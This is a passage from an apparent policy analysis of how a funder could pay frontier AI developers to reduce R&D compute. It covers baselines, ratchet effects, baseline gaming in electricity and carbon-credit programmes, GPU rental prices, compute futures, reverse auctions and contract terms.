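| Comparison group that grows 3.5-fold | 1,962 | 617 | $1,542 million |
| Developer's declaration, inflated by 20% | 2,018 | 673 | $1,682 million |

### What fast growth does to a 20% cut

A funder used to paying for cuts in electricity use or milk production might ask for 20% less compute than last year. This developer used 561 million GPU-hours last year, so it would have to use 449 million, and the funder would pay $280 million for the reduction of 112 million. But the developer would otherwise have used 1,682 million GPU-hours, so it would give up 1,233 million and receive about $0.23 for each.

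It would almost certainly refuse. If its profit on an extra GPU-hour keeps rising along the straight line in the earlier example, cutting to 449 million GPU-hours would cost it about $1.6 billion, nearly six times what the funder is offering.

People who are enrolled anyway may also make no effort if their target is out of reach. In the summer of 2005, California's three largest private utilities gave a 20% discount to households that used 20% less electricity than in the summer of 2004. *Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies* (Ito, 2015) found that most of the response came from households already close to the target, and detected no response from those far from it. A household might be far from its target because of a hot summer or a new baby, while the AI developer starts the year planning to use 3.75 times its target because it is growing.

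So the funder has to pay for reductions below a forecast. A 20% cut from the forecast of 1,682 million GPU-hours is 336 million, and the developer receives $841 million for it. On the same profit line, the cut loses the developer only about $117 million, so it would readily accept the contract.

Now suppose the developer tells the funder that it plans to use 2,018 million GPU-hours, which is 20% too high, and then trains exactly as it had intended. The credited reduction is again 336 million GPU-hours and the payment is again $841 million, but this time the developer also keeps the $117 million. It only has to claim that R&D will take 77% of its fleet's time instead of 64%, which doesn't require claiming that it will buy more chips.

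Even an honest forecast can be far off. If the developer's use is forecast to triple but could plausibly double or quadruple, the forecast could be wrong by 561 million GPU-hours in either direction. That error is worth $1.4 billion and is larger than the reduction the funder wants to buy.

### Why a moving baseline weakens the reward

A rolling baseline is updated each year, which seems to solve the growth problem, but it also falls when the developer cuts its compute. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers knew it well, because a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher one the next year.

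Let xₜ be the developer's R&D compute in year t and s the payment per GPU-hour. If last year's use is this year's baseline, the developer receives

s(xₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

this year and s(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) next year. An extra GPU-hour this year therefore loses the developer s now and earns it s a year later. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The reward for cutting one GPU-hour is then

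s − δs = s(1 − δ)

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, only a tenth of the payment is left, or $0.25 out of $2.50. A permanent cut has the same problem. The developer earns $2.50 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the baseline falls to the new level of compute. At this discount factor, a single payment of $2.50 is worth the same as $0.25 a year forever.

Averaging over three years helps a little. Each GPU-hour then counts for a third in each of the next three baselines, so the reward is

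s[1 − (δ + δ² + δ³)/3]

which at δ = 0.9 is about 19% of s, or $0.47. A ten-year average would preserve 41%, but ten years ago frontier developers used so little compute that the average would be meaningless.

Multiplying last year's use by expected growth, so that the baseline is g times xₜ₋₁, is the worst option because it can reward developers for using more compute. The reward for a cut becomes s(1 − δg), which is −1.7s when g is 3 and δ is 0.9. An extra GPU-hour this year reduces this year's payment by $2.50 but adds three GPU-hours to next year's baseline, which are worth $7.50 then, or $6.75 today after discounting. The developer therefore gains $4.25, minus the cost of electricity, by running a chip for an extra hour, whatever it computes. The reward for a cut is negative whenever g exceeds 1/δ, which here means growth above about 11% a year.

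The formulas assume that the developer expects the programme to continue and keep paying it. In the final year the developer has no later baseline to protect, so it gets the full $2.50 for each hour it cuts. A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet if the base period is over when the developer hears about it. If the base period is still running, each extra hour the developer uses before the programme starts is worth $2.25 to it under a one-year contract, and more under a longer one.

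### Who signs up

A forecast can be right on average and still be wrong for the developers who accept the offer. Suppose three developers each used 561 million GPU-hours last year, and the funder expects each to triple its use. In private, one plans to double its use, one to triple it and one to quadruple it, so the average matches the funder's forecast.

The developer that planned to double its training compute can now collect $1.4 billion without changing its plans. The developer that planned to quadruple has to give up 561 million GPU-hours before it receives any payment, and may well decline to take part. The funder therefore pays the most to the developer whose growth was slowing anyway.

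A rebate can pay for reductions that would have happened anyway, even when nobody chooses to join. California's utilities enrolled every eligible household automatically and gave a discount to those that cut their summer use by at least 20%. Ito found that, in years without a rebate, 14.3% of one utility's customers cut their use by that much between 2003 and 2004, and 6.8% did between 1999 and 2000, when the second summer was hotter. In the 2005 programme, about 8% of the three utilities' residential customers earned the discount, which is within the range one would expect if the utilities had offered nothing.

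Ito measured the rebate's effect by comparing households that opened their accounts shortly before the eligibility cutoff in June 2004 with those that opened them shortly after. Nobody had heard of the programme then, so the two groups should have been otherwise similar. The rebate had no detectable effect near the coast and reduced electricity use by 4% inland, where summers are hot and more people have air conditioning. The utilities paid out about $25 million, or 17.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour the programme saved. Inland savings cost only 2.5 cents each, so most of the money went to coastal households that would have used less anyway.

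Allowing people to join after the fact makes self-selection much worse. Joint Implementation, a carbon market under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let projects in industrialised countries earn credits for reducing emissions and sell them abroad. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), from the Stockholm Environment Institute, found that countries approved almost half of all projects in 2012, the last year of the Protocol's first commitment period. Those projects all claimed credits for earlier years, and together they received 71% of all credits. One project received its credits less than 40 days after its first official endorsement.

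The institute then examined a random sample of projects to see whether the credits had plausibly caused the reductions. It judged 26 of 54 claims implausible, and those projects had received 73% of the sample's credits. The institute admits that some of these judgements are subjective, but it is hard to argue that credits caused a project that began ten years before anyone applied for them. A compute programme should at least require developers to enrol before the year begins and should never pay for past years.

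### How participants push the baseline up

In Anaheim, California, the baseline was too generous to begin with. *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, by the economist Frank Wolak, analyses an experiment there with 123 households between June and mid-October 2005. On certain days, the city's utility paid the treatment group for using less electricity at peak hours than a reference level. This cut their use at those times by 12% relative to the control group, but the utility paid for reductions almost seven times as large. A compute programme with an equally inaccurate baseline would pay about $17 for each GPU-hour it actually prevented, at a nominal price of $2.50.

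Wolak also found that much of the drop in use on event days was relative to unusually high use on other days. This is consistent with households trying to raise their reference levels, although there were too few households to assume that all of them were doing so. The control group exposed the problem. Without it, the utility would have had only its own payment records, which made the programme look hugely successful.

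Staff at Camden Yards, Baltimore's baseball stadium, deliberately raised its baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Enerwise, a company that enrolled electricity customers in PJM's programmes, signed up the state authority that owns the stadium. One of PJM's methods compared a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the surrounding hours. Staff testified that Enerwise told them to turn on everything they could before an event. Before a test in August 2009, they switched on the stadium lights and air handlers, then powered them down 15 minutes before it began. They did much the same before three real emergencies in 2010. PJM investigated after witnesses reported that the lights had come on for an emergency on a day without an Orioles home game.

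The trick earned nobody any money. Enerwise had exceeded its total commitment for the area in 2009 even without the lights, and in 2010 PJM noticed the unusual loads and refused to use that baseline method. Enerwise accepted the facts without admitting to market manipulation. It paid a penalty of $780,000 and spent another $500,000 on better equipment. It also gave up $20,726 in profit unrelated to the lights, which PJM had paid it for a backup generator that could not run reliably alongside another one.

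An inflated baseline would be harder to spot in a data centre than floodlights left on over an empty field. The example developer left 61 million GPU-hours idle last year. If it had known that last year would be the baseline, it could have filled those hours with pointless experiments for about $6 million in electricity, at roughly ten cents an hour. This would have raised the baseline enough to earn the developer $153 million in every year of the contract. An auditor would have trouble detecting the scheme from the job logs, because thousands of small experiments lead nowhere in any year.

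In the most damaging case, factories made more pollution in order to be paid for destroying it. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned thousands of carbon credits. Two Russian projects that destroyed the gas under Joint Implementation at first followed rules that kept the plants from earning more by producing more waste. In June 2011 the projects switched to rules without these safeguards and applied them back to the start of 2010.

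According to *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the plants' monitoring data and found that waste gas jumped to unprecedented levels in the same quarter that the safeguards ended. The same happened with sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another waste gas that the projects destroyed. Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product, and the amount of product changed little. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF₆ at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of the credits they earned in the period without safeguards.

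Outside auditors didn't stop this. The firm that checked the two projects raised no objection to the new incentive, and approved reports in which a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it had produced. According to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015), host countries issued 97% of Joint Implementation credits without international oversight, and Russia had little reason to be strict because its emission targets were already easy to meet.

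Although chips are easy to count, a compute programme would reward developers for buying more of them if it let the baseline rise with the number they own. If the funder assumes that R&D takes 64% of every chip's time, each extra H100 adds about 5,600 GPU-hours to the baseline and $14,000 a year to the payment. Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000, so the programme would refund nearly half of that within a year, and the developer could meanwhile use the chip to serve customers.

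### Making the baseline harder to inflate

The simplest way to keep participants from inflating their baselines is to use a base period that ended before anyone announced the programme. California did this with its 2005 rebate, which it announced in the spring and measured against the previous summer. The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market for projects in developing countries, left a gap in its HFC-23 programme. Regulators announced the programme in 2003 but based plants' baselines on data up to the end of 2004, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). Plants had a year or more to raise their emissions, and earlier research suggests that they did.

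For AI, the July letter may already have served as the announcement, since any developer could guess after it that a limit or payment might come. The first half of 2026 is therefore a safer base period than the second. Anthropic has also already disclosed its spending on compute for that first half.

The mechanism also excluded plants that had not operated for at least three years of the base period. A similar rule would stop a developer from creating a new subsidiary with a generous baseline, but it would also exclude young AI companies, some of which will grow fastest. Each newcomer could instead get a standard baseline, but Bornstein and Bedi point out that in credit programmes of that kind, every entrant below the baseline earns credits, so the total can keep rising.

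A base period from early 2026 will be badly out of date by 2028, so the funder needs to scale it by a growth factor. The ratchet formula shows that this factor must not depend on what the developer itself does. Growth in other developers' R&D compute would work while the funder is paying only one developer. Once the funder is paying all of them, their cuts lower the growth factor, and each developer gets less credit because the others have cut. Worldwide deliveries of AI chips are a better index, as long as developers keep buying chips and move them to work other than R&D. The index won't match any individual company's growth, but no single developer can change it much.

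Audited budgets can narrow the error. A funder could ask for the chip orders, power contracts and spending plans that the developer gave its board and investors before it knew about the payment. Exaggerating in those documents is expensive, because the developer has to pay for the chips or explain to shareholders why it never bought them. But the documents are better evidence of the fleet's size than of how the developer will divide it, and the developer in the example could produce its false forecast by changing only the division.

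Budgets also need sceptical review. At the Russian plants, one audit firm confirmed that the operators had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the project began, but another firm later confirmed that they hadn't.

Choosing participants by lottery deals with self-selection directly. The funder invites applications, pays a randomly chosen half, and uses the other half as the comparison group. This kind of design revealed the sevenfold error in Anaheim. Comparisons without random assignment can be badly misleading. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* describes households in Northern California that tended to use more electricity after applying for rebates on efficient appliances. One plausible reason is that people buy appliances when they are moving or having children. *Go for the Silver?* compares nonrandomised estimates with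 randomised experiments on electricity pricing, and attributes the errors to self-selection and to spillovers, where the programme affects hours or people it doesn't target.

Using a lottery to choose which companies to pay would not settle much, because there are too few leading AI developers. There are only 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if the three paid companies all used less compute than the three unpaid ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The unpaid companies would also react, and might speed up to overtake a rival that is holding back or slow down because they have less to copy. Either way, their compute use would no longer show how much the paid companies would have used without payment.

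Paying the same developers in randomly chosen months would give more data, but a developer can easily postpone a training run until an unpaid month. Anaheim's households did not noticeably shift their electricity use to the day before or after an event, but air conditioning on one day can't replace air conditioning on another.

A lottery might be more useful for getting honest declarations. Each developer states how much it plans to use, and puts down a deposit. With probability q the funder then buys no reduction from it and instead deducts a charge f for every GPU-hour by which actual use falls short of the declaration. Otherwise it pays s per GPU-hour below the declaration as usual. Overstating by one hour earns s with probability 1 − q and costs f with probability q, so lying does not pay if

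f ≥ s(1 − q)/q

If the funder randomly holds one developer in four to its declaration, the charge has to be at least $7.50 per GPU-hour. A developer selected this way could still avoid the charge by running useless jobs until it reaches the number it declared. This costs little on idle chips, but at last year's rate the example developer will have only about 184 million idle GPU-hours. If it overstated by 336 million, it would have to take chips away from customers to avoid the charge. The scheme therefore limits lying but doesn't eliminate it, and it causes some extra computing when developers run useless jobs.

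Finally, the funder can set the baseline below its best estimate. HFC-23 offers good evidence for doing so. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in developing countries produced significantly less of the gas in periods when they could not earn credits, and proposed an ambitious benchmark as the baseline. But unlike the Russian plants after 2011, most of these plants already had a fixed limit on their credits. Regulators set this limit by multiplying a plant's highest refrigerant output in the base period by its lowest ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, or by 3% if that was lower, and kept it constant for years while the industry grew.

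Munnings and colleagues estimated what this did at 12 plants in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. In their middle scenario for growth, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have emitted and none for 5,941 tonnes that they did prevent, so the two errors almost cancel out. The balance depends heavily on the growth assumption. In the low scenario, the undeserved credits exceed the uncredited reductions by 7,977 tonnes, and in the high scenario they fall short by 34,000. Still, the fixed, cautious limit led to a much smaller share of undeserved credits than a baseline that followed the plants' own behaviour: 14% of the total in the middle scenario and 28% in the low one, compared with at least 66% at the Russian plants without safeguards.

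But the plants accepted a low baseline because destroying HFC-23 cost them very little. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, and the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and hardly anything to run. The plants could afford to destroy thousands of tonnes unpaid in order to be paid for the rest. Munnings and colleagues warn that other kinds of projects may not be able to afford unpaid reductions. Reducing training compute is one of those kinds, since a developer that trains less gives up something it badly wants.

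The funder still has some room to set the baseline below an accurate forecast. The example developer loses about $117 million by cutting from 1,682 million GPU-hours to 1,346 million. With a baseline of 1,400 million, the funder would pay it $136 million, which still covers the loss and is about $700 million less than the funder would pay using the accurate forecast. But if a developer had planned to quadruple its use and its profit line has the same slope, getting down to 1,346 million would cost it about $835 million. It would just about accept the $841 million paid under the higher baseline, and would turn down the $136 million. A lower baseline therefore saves money on developers that were growing slowly, but the developers with the most compute to give up would refuse the offer.

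## Setting the payment when compute has no settled market price

The example developer has 336 million GPU-hours of reduction to sell when the reduction is measured against an accurate forecast. The $2.50 it received for each GPU-hour was an invented price. Electricity programmes don't have to invent one, because wholesale power has a public price that changes every few minutes.

### What the market price does in an electricity programme

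A grid operator can use the price of power to work out what a reduction is worth. If power costs $150 per megawatt-hour on a hot afternoon, a factory that uses 10 megawatt-hours less saves the grid about $1,500 in generation costs.

The market price also determines what a seller owes for a shortfall. Suppose the factory sells that reduction a day ahead for $1,500 and then delivers only 6 of the 10 megawatt-hours. It has to buy back the missing 4 at the price on the day. If that price has risen to $300 per megawatt-hour, the factory returns $1,200 of the $1,500.

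Finally, the price makes implausible bids easier to spot. Grid operators know roughly what fuel costs, so an offer at ten times the usual price stands out. In the US, they have to verify the costs behind any offer above $1,000 per megawatt-hour before it can set the market price.

If a developer in a compute programme keeps training during an hour it was supposed to stop, the funder can't buy a replacement reduction on a market, so the contract has to set the penalty. If a developer asks for $40 per GPU-hour, the funder has no fuel cost to compare it with. Nor can anyone look up what the hour would have earned, as a bitcoin miner can when a grid operator pays it to switch off.

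Even with a good market price, regulators must decide how much of it to pay. Order 745, which the US energy regulator FERC issued in 2011, requires grid operators to pay for a reduction in electricity use at the full wholesale price, as they would pay a power station. The rule applies when the reduction can help balance the grid and the resulting fall in prices saves other customers more than the payments cost.

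Many economists objected that this pays the customer twice. For example, a factory that buys power at a fixed $100 per megawatt-hour when the wholesale price is $150 saves $100 on its bill and receives $150 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't use. It would therefore give up production worth as much as $250 to avoid generation that costs $150. The critics would have paid it only the $50 difference between the wholesale price and its fixed rate. FERC replied that a reduction balances the grid as well as extra generation does and that customers face barriers to taking part. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2016, finding that FERC had explained its choice adequately, but it did not decide whether the economists were right.

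The objection carries over to compute in a slightly different form. Let v be the value to the developer of an hour of R&D, and r what the chip earns in the best other use that the contract allows. To accept, the developer needs at least

v − r

If an hour of R&D on a chip is worth $8 to the developer and it can rent the chip out for $2.74, it needs a payment of only $5.26 to break even. If the contract requires the chip to stand idle, the developer earns no rent and needs about $7.90 ($8 minus about ten cents of saved electricity). Requiring idle chips is more expensive, but it prevents the developer from renting them to a rival that trains on them.

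So the funder subtracts the rental price, r, from the value of the R&D, v, to set the payment. Paying the rental price for each hour, as Order 745 would suggest, gives too much to a developer whose R&D is worth little more than rent and too little to one that is racing. The funder needs to know both r and v, and r is easier to find.

### What it costs to rent a chip

A resource's opportunity cost is what it would earn in its best alternative use, which can differ a lot from what the owner paid for it. The price of a $30,000 H100, spread over six years, comes to $0.57 an hour, or about $0.67 with electricity, not counting the building, networking and staff. A developer would be foolish to sell the chip's hours at that price when it could rent them out for several times as much.

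The multiple depends on the source. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts in *The Great GPU Shortage*, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares rents paid with rents advertised. The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports on SpaceX, which now rents out much of the computing capacity it built for xAI. The H200 in the table is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 is from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

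| Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Transaction index, mid-October | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Median advertised rate, mid-October | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Nebius list price from 1 October | 4.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| H200 | SpaceX offer for delivery in early 2027 | about 5 | Sen |
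| H200 | Transaction price from the data company Ornn | 6.53 | Sen |
| B200 | Nebius list price from 1 October | 8.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| Blackwell | SpaceX, smaller clusters, after a price cut | 10 to 12 | Sen |

The H100 has four prices, and the highest is nearly twice the lowest. Converting the other chips to H100-equivalents doesn't produce a single price either. An H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, yet it rents for about twice as much because its larger memory suits today's models. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the ratio used earlier for a newer chip, Nebius charges $3.40 per H100-equivalent on a B200 and $4.50 on an H100. SMM (2026), a Shanghai company best known for metal prices, publishes an index that converts several chips into H100 units, but it covers only rentals in China.

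Prices also change quickly, and not all in the same way. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing rises since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. In November, contract prices for two of the newest chips fell 10%, according to a SemiAnalysis post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and were rising significantly for large blocks with good networking. Musk has an interest in saying this because he has chips to rent out, but if he is right, an index built mainly from small rentals could fall while the clusters that developers use for big training runs get more expensive.

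### How little of the market the indexes cover

Most compute never reaches a public market because large developers own chips or rent them under multi-year private contracts. CoreWeave, one of the biggest GPU rental companies, has a $104 billion backlog of signed contracts, and Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* quotes its finance chief as saying that only a very limited share of its fleet is coming up for renewal. SemiAnalysis found that short-term capacity was sold out across all GPU types early in the year. A rental price is not much use for valuing 336 million hours if nobody can rent a chip at that price.

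The indexes are therefore based on the part of the market their publishers can see. SemiAnalysis combines prices from rental sites with a survey of private contracts, but according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the survey covers only the H100. The index also rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step, which protects it from errors and crude manipulation but could delay its response to a real shock. S&P Global Energy recently launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, which cover on-demand and interruptible rentals but leave out the long contracts that developers rely on.

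The uncertainty shows in estimates of the whole market. The economist Federico Bandi put the value of a year's output from the world's installed AI chips at between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion.

Futures might help set the payment. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date, so a funder and a developer could look up what traders expect an H100 to rent for in 2028 and write that price into a three-year agreement. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs the largest US futures exchanges, announced two such contracts, one for the H100 and one for the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month. No chips are delivered. At the end of the month, the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and an index from the data company Silicon Data, so a one-cent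 move in the hourly price changes the payment by $7.30 per contract. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months. The example developer's reduction equals about 461,000 contracts.

Trading was due to begin on 5 October, but regulators have not yet allowed it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives, asked for public comment in August. Its preliminary view, given in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), is that prices are set mainly in opaque private deals, that dominant companies may be able to manipulate them, and that compute may not yet be interchangeable or widely traded enough for a futures market. The CFTC asks whether it should permit a contract that settles on data it may be unable to observe or verify, and what would stop a company that rents out chips from moving an index by changing its own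 posted rate.

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that more than 100 responses had arrived by late October. The CFTC is extending its review by at least 60 days, so trading cannot start before early 2027, according to udn's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which cites the Financial Times. The delay also affects the exchange operator ICE's rival plan to use Ornn's index. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, is unhappy about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product.

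The CFTC's worry about manipulation also applies to a payment programme. If the funder pays the index price for 336 million GPU-hours, each ten-cent rise in the index adds about $34 million to the developer's payment. SpaceX both develops AI and rents out chips on a large scale, so it could be paid at a price it helps to set. Averaging several indexes over a year would make the price harder to manipulate. The contract could also exclude any transaction that involves a participant, although with so few large companies in the market, that might not leave many transactions to average.

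### What an hour is worth in a race

Even a perfect rental index would measure only the rent, r, and the value of R&D to the developer, v, can be far higher. A developer that can freely rent chips in and out does R&D until one more hour is worth no more than the rent. Giving up the first hours costs it almost nothing, which is why the profit line in the earlier example starts from zero at 1,682 million. Each further hour costs more, and the rental market doesn't show how fast that cost rises.

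Large rental contracts give some indication of what compute is worth to AI companies. Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble*, a post on an opinion blog, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent 222,000 GPUs from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, and Google 110,000 for $920 million. At 730 hours a month, that is $7.70 per GPU-hour for Anthropic and about $11.50 for Google. Part of the premium over the H100 index pays for newer chips and for having so many of them in one place. But Anthropic presumably expects to gain at least $7.70 from each GPU-hour, whether it uses the time to serve customers or train models.

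The same deals suggest that the owner of those chips valued the rent more than the R&D it could have done with them. Musk reportedly told engineers to prioritise revenue per GPU over performance on AI benchmarks. A programme could probably buy reductions from SpaceX for much less than from Anthropic, but a developer that already prefers renting out its chips is a poor target if the aim is to slow frontier AI development.

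Another way to estimate v is to value the delay. Under the formula given earlier, a 20% cut puts the developer about 40 days behind if its compute triples and its algorithms improve 2.5-fold each year. Suppose its next model will bring in an extra $2 billion of profit a month. A 40-day delay then costs about $2.7 billion, or $8 for each of the 336 million GPU-hours. That assumes the developer gets the same profits a little later. The loss is larger if a rival takes its customers in the meantime. At OpenAI's reported target valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 1% fall in value is $14 billion, or $42 for each of the same GPU-hours. A company of that size would have more GPU-hours, though, which would lower the figure.

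The table shows the price of the example developer's reduction at the H100 transaction index and at multiples of it. For scale, the last column uses Anthropic's later and larger commitment to SpaceX, which Sen puts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with monthly payments rising to $3.1 billion.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 336 million GPU-hours | Months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at the full rate |
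|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transaction index) | $0.92 billion | 0.3 |
| $3.53 (advertised rate) | $1.19 billion | 0.4 |
| $8.22 (three times the index) | $2.77 billion | 0.9 |
| $27.40 (ten times the index) | $9.22 billion | 3.0 |

Even at ten times the index, the payment equals only three months of one company's bill from one supplier. The industry could afford that, but few charitable foundations could.

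But the example developer is fairly small. Anthropic's R&D compute costs about $12 billion a year at the rate it spent in the first half. If that compute tripled at constant prices, a 20% cut would be worth roughly $7 billion at the price Anthropic pays for compute, and $21 billion at three times that price. Slowing all the leading American developers by 20% could easily cost tens of billions of dollars a year, for a delay of about six weeks. The next year would cost more because it would start from a larger baseline.

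The funder can also use these totals to set a limit on what it will pay. Each of the example developer's 40 days of delay costs $23 million at the index price and $228 million at ten times that price. A funder should decide what a day of delay is worth to it before asking developers what they want, because otherwise it will have only their demands to compare prices against.

### Posting a price or negotiating one

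The simplest way to find v is to post a price and see who accepts. The EU did this with milk in 2016, offering every dairy farmer 14 cents for each kilogram not delivered. A compute funder could offer $2.74 for each GPU-hour cut below the baseline. If no developer signed up, the funder would have learned at little expense that a GPU-hour of R&D is worth more than that, and could raise the offer. But developers who expect a better offer next quarter will wait for it, and their compute will keep growing while they wait. With only a handful of developers, a posted price can also produce no reduction, or far more than the funder budgeted for.

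In a negotiation, the funder can ask each developer for internal forecasts and pay different developers different prices. But the developer still knows its own v and has an incentive to exaggerate it. When Germany decided to phase out coal power, it negotiated with RWE and LEAG, which owned nearly all the large plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. In 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation because it doubted that the payments were limited to the minimum necessary, and it did not approve RWE's share until December 2023. Officials needed almost three years to check the value of old power stations, whose output sells at a public price, so they would probably do no better with a research programme at a secretive AI company.

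### Germany's auctions for closing coal plants

Germany used reverse auctions for hard coal plants, which had many more owners. In a reverse auction, sellers compete and those who ask for the least money win. Each owner stated how much it wanted per megawatt of capacity to stop burning coal for good. The Federal Network Agency, which ran the auctions, accepted bids until it had the capacity it wanted, and paid each winner its own bid. The law set a ceiling on bids, which fell over the years.

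The agency ranked bids by dividing the price asked per megawatt by the plant's average annual carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt over the previous three years. If two owners both asked for €60,000 per megawatt, and one plant had emitted 4,000 tonnes a year per megawatt and the other 2,000, the first bid counted as €15 per tonne and the second as €30, so the first won. A compute programme would need a similar correction, because a GPU-hour given up by the leading developer probably causes more delay than one given up by a company a year behind.

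The agency's results for the first four rounds were:

| Bidding deadline | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity awarded (MW) | Winning bids | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Range of winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 11 | 165,000 | 6,047 to 150,000 |
| January 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 3 | 155,000 | 0 to 59,000 |
| April 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 11 | 155,000 | 0 to 155,000 |
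| October 2021 | 433 | 533 | 3 | 116,000 | 75,000 to 116,000 |

The first round cost €317 million, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. Paying every winner the ceiling would have cost €790 million, so competition saved the government 60%. The bids also showed how much the owners' costs differed. RWE received €216 million for two plants with about a third of the capacity, while the other winners shared €101 million. Officials could not have guessed these differences, and offering every owner a price high enough for RWE would have greatly overpaid most of the others.

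In January 2021 the owners offered much more capacity than the agency wanted, and no winner got more than €59,000. One bid of zero suggests that the owner would have closed the plant anyway. In April the agency asked for more than the owners offered, so every valid bid won, however high, and the highest equaled the ceiling. The March 2022 round also fell short, and the agency awarded 1,016 of the 1,223 megawatts it sought.

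Besides competition, the owners faced pressure from the law, which provided for compulsory closures without compensation later in the phase-out. An owner that held out for more money therefore risked getting no payment at all.

### Why three or four bidders may not be enough

A compute auction would resemble the April auction more than the January one. Suppose a funder wants a reduction of 1,000 million GPU-hours and each leading developer can offer at most 336 million. Three developers can together supply 1,009 million, so the funder needs all three. Each developer can work this out and bid the ceiling price. If the ceiling is three times the rental index, the programme costs $8.3 billion, even if all three would have accepted the index price of $2.74 an hour, or $2.8 billion in total.

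A fourth developer helps, because any three can then meet the target and the highest bidder may get nothing. But if two of the four hold out, the other two can offer only 673 million. Two companies can easily arrive at high bids without discussing them, especially when the auction repeats every year and each can see the other's previous bid.

The funder could create competition by asking for a smaller total cut in compute. If the target is 600 million GPU-hours and there are three developers, two can meet it and one has to lose. The German auctions kept prices down this way. It did no harm there, because closing one coal plant doesn't make the plant next door more dangerous. In AI, the losing bidder is a rival that keeps training at full speed, so the two winners will have asked for higher payments. The funder therefore wants every developer to take part, which gives each of them a veto.

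Conditional bids could reduce this problem. A developer might ask for $15 per GPU-hour if it slows down alone and $3 if all its main rivals do too. The funder collects both bids sealed and signs the contracts only if enough developers qualify for the lower price. This lets developers reveal how much of v comes from the race. It doesn't stop the last developer from demanding a very high price to join, so the auction also needs a price ceiling above which the funder is prepared to walk away.

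A threat to walk away is more convincing if developers would then face something worse. A government can announce, as Germany did, that the ceiling will fall each year and that a compulsory limit without compensation will follow. A developer that expects this limit should accept far less than v, since refusing the money would only postpone the cut. A charitable foundation can't make that threat, and would probably have to pay close to what the race is worth.

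## Writing the commitment and penalising shortfalls

A developer that has agreed on a price may still break its promise. It can agree to cut 336 million GPU-hours and then decide in June to use them after all, or it can report a cut that never happened. The contract has to deal with both, and the parties have to write it before either knows how valuable the compute will become.

### What the contract has to fix

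For the example developer, with the price still at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the main terms might look like this:

| Term | Possible wording for the example developer |
|---|---|
| Quantity | At most 1,346 million GPU-hours of R&D, which is 336 million below the baseline |
| Period | One year, with a separate limit for each quarter |
| Payment schedule | The funder pays for each quarter after the auditor confirms it |
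| Measurement | H100-equivalent GPU-hours, with conversion ratios and an error margin fixed at signing |
| Permitted exceptions | Up to 20 million extra GPU-hours for emergencies, which the developer reports within a week |
| Shortfall penalty | A charge for each missing GPU-hour the developer admits to, and a larger fine for each one it hides |
| Repayment | The developer returns earlier payments if it catches up on the lost R&D later |
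| Exit | Six months' notice and a fee |

The quarterly limits matter because they keep the developer from doing nearly all of the year's R&D in the first half. Once its fleet has tripled, it has 1,314 million GPU-hours available every half-year. Under a yearly limit alone, it could put every chip on R&D until July, do almost none for the rest of the year, and still collect the full $841 million. By July it would have done 56% more R&D than it would have without the payment.

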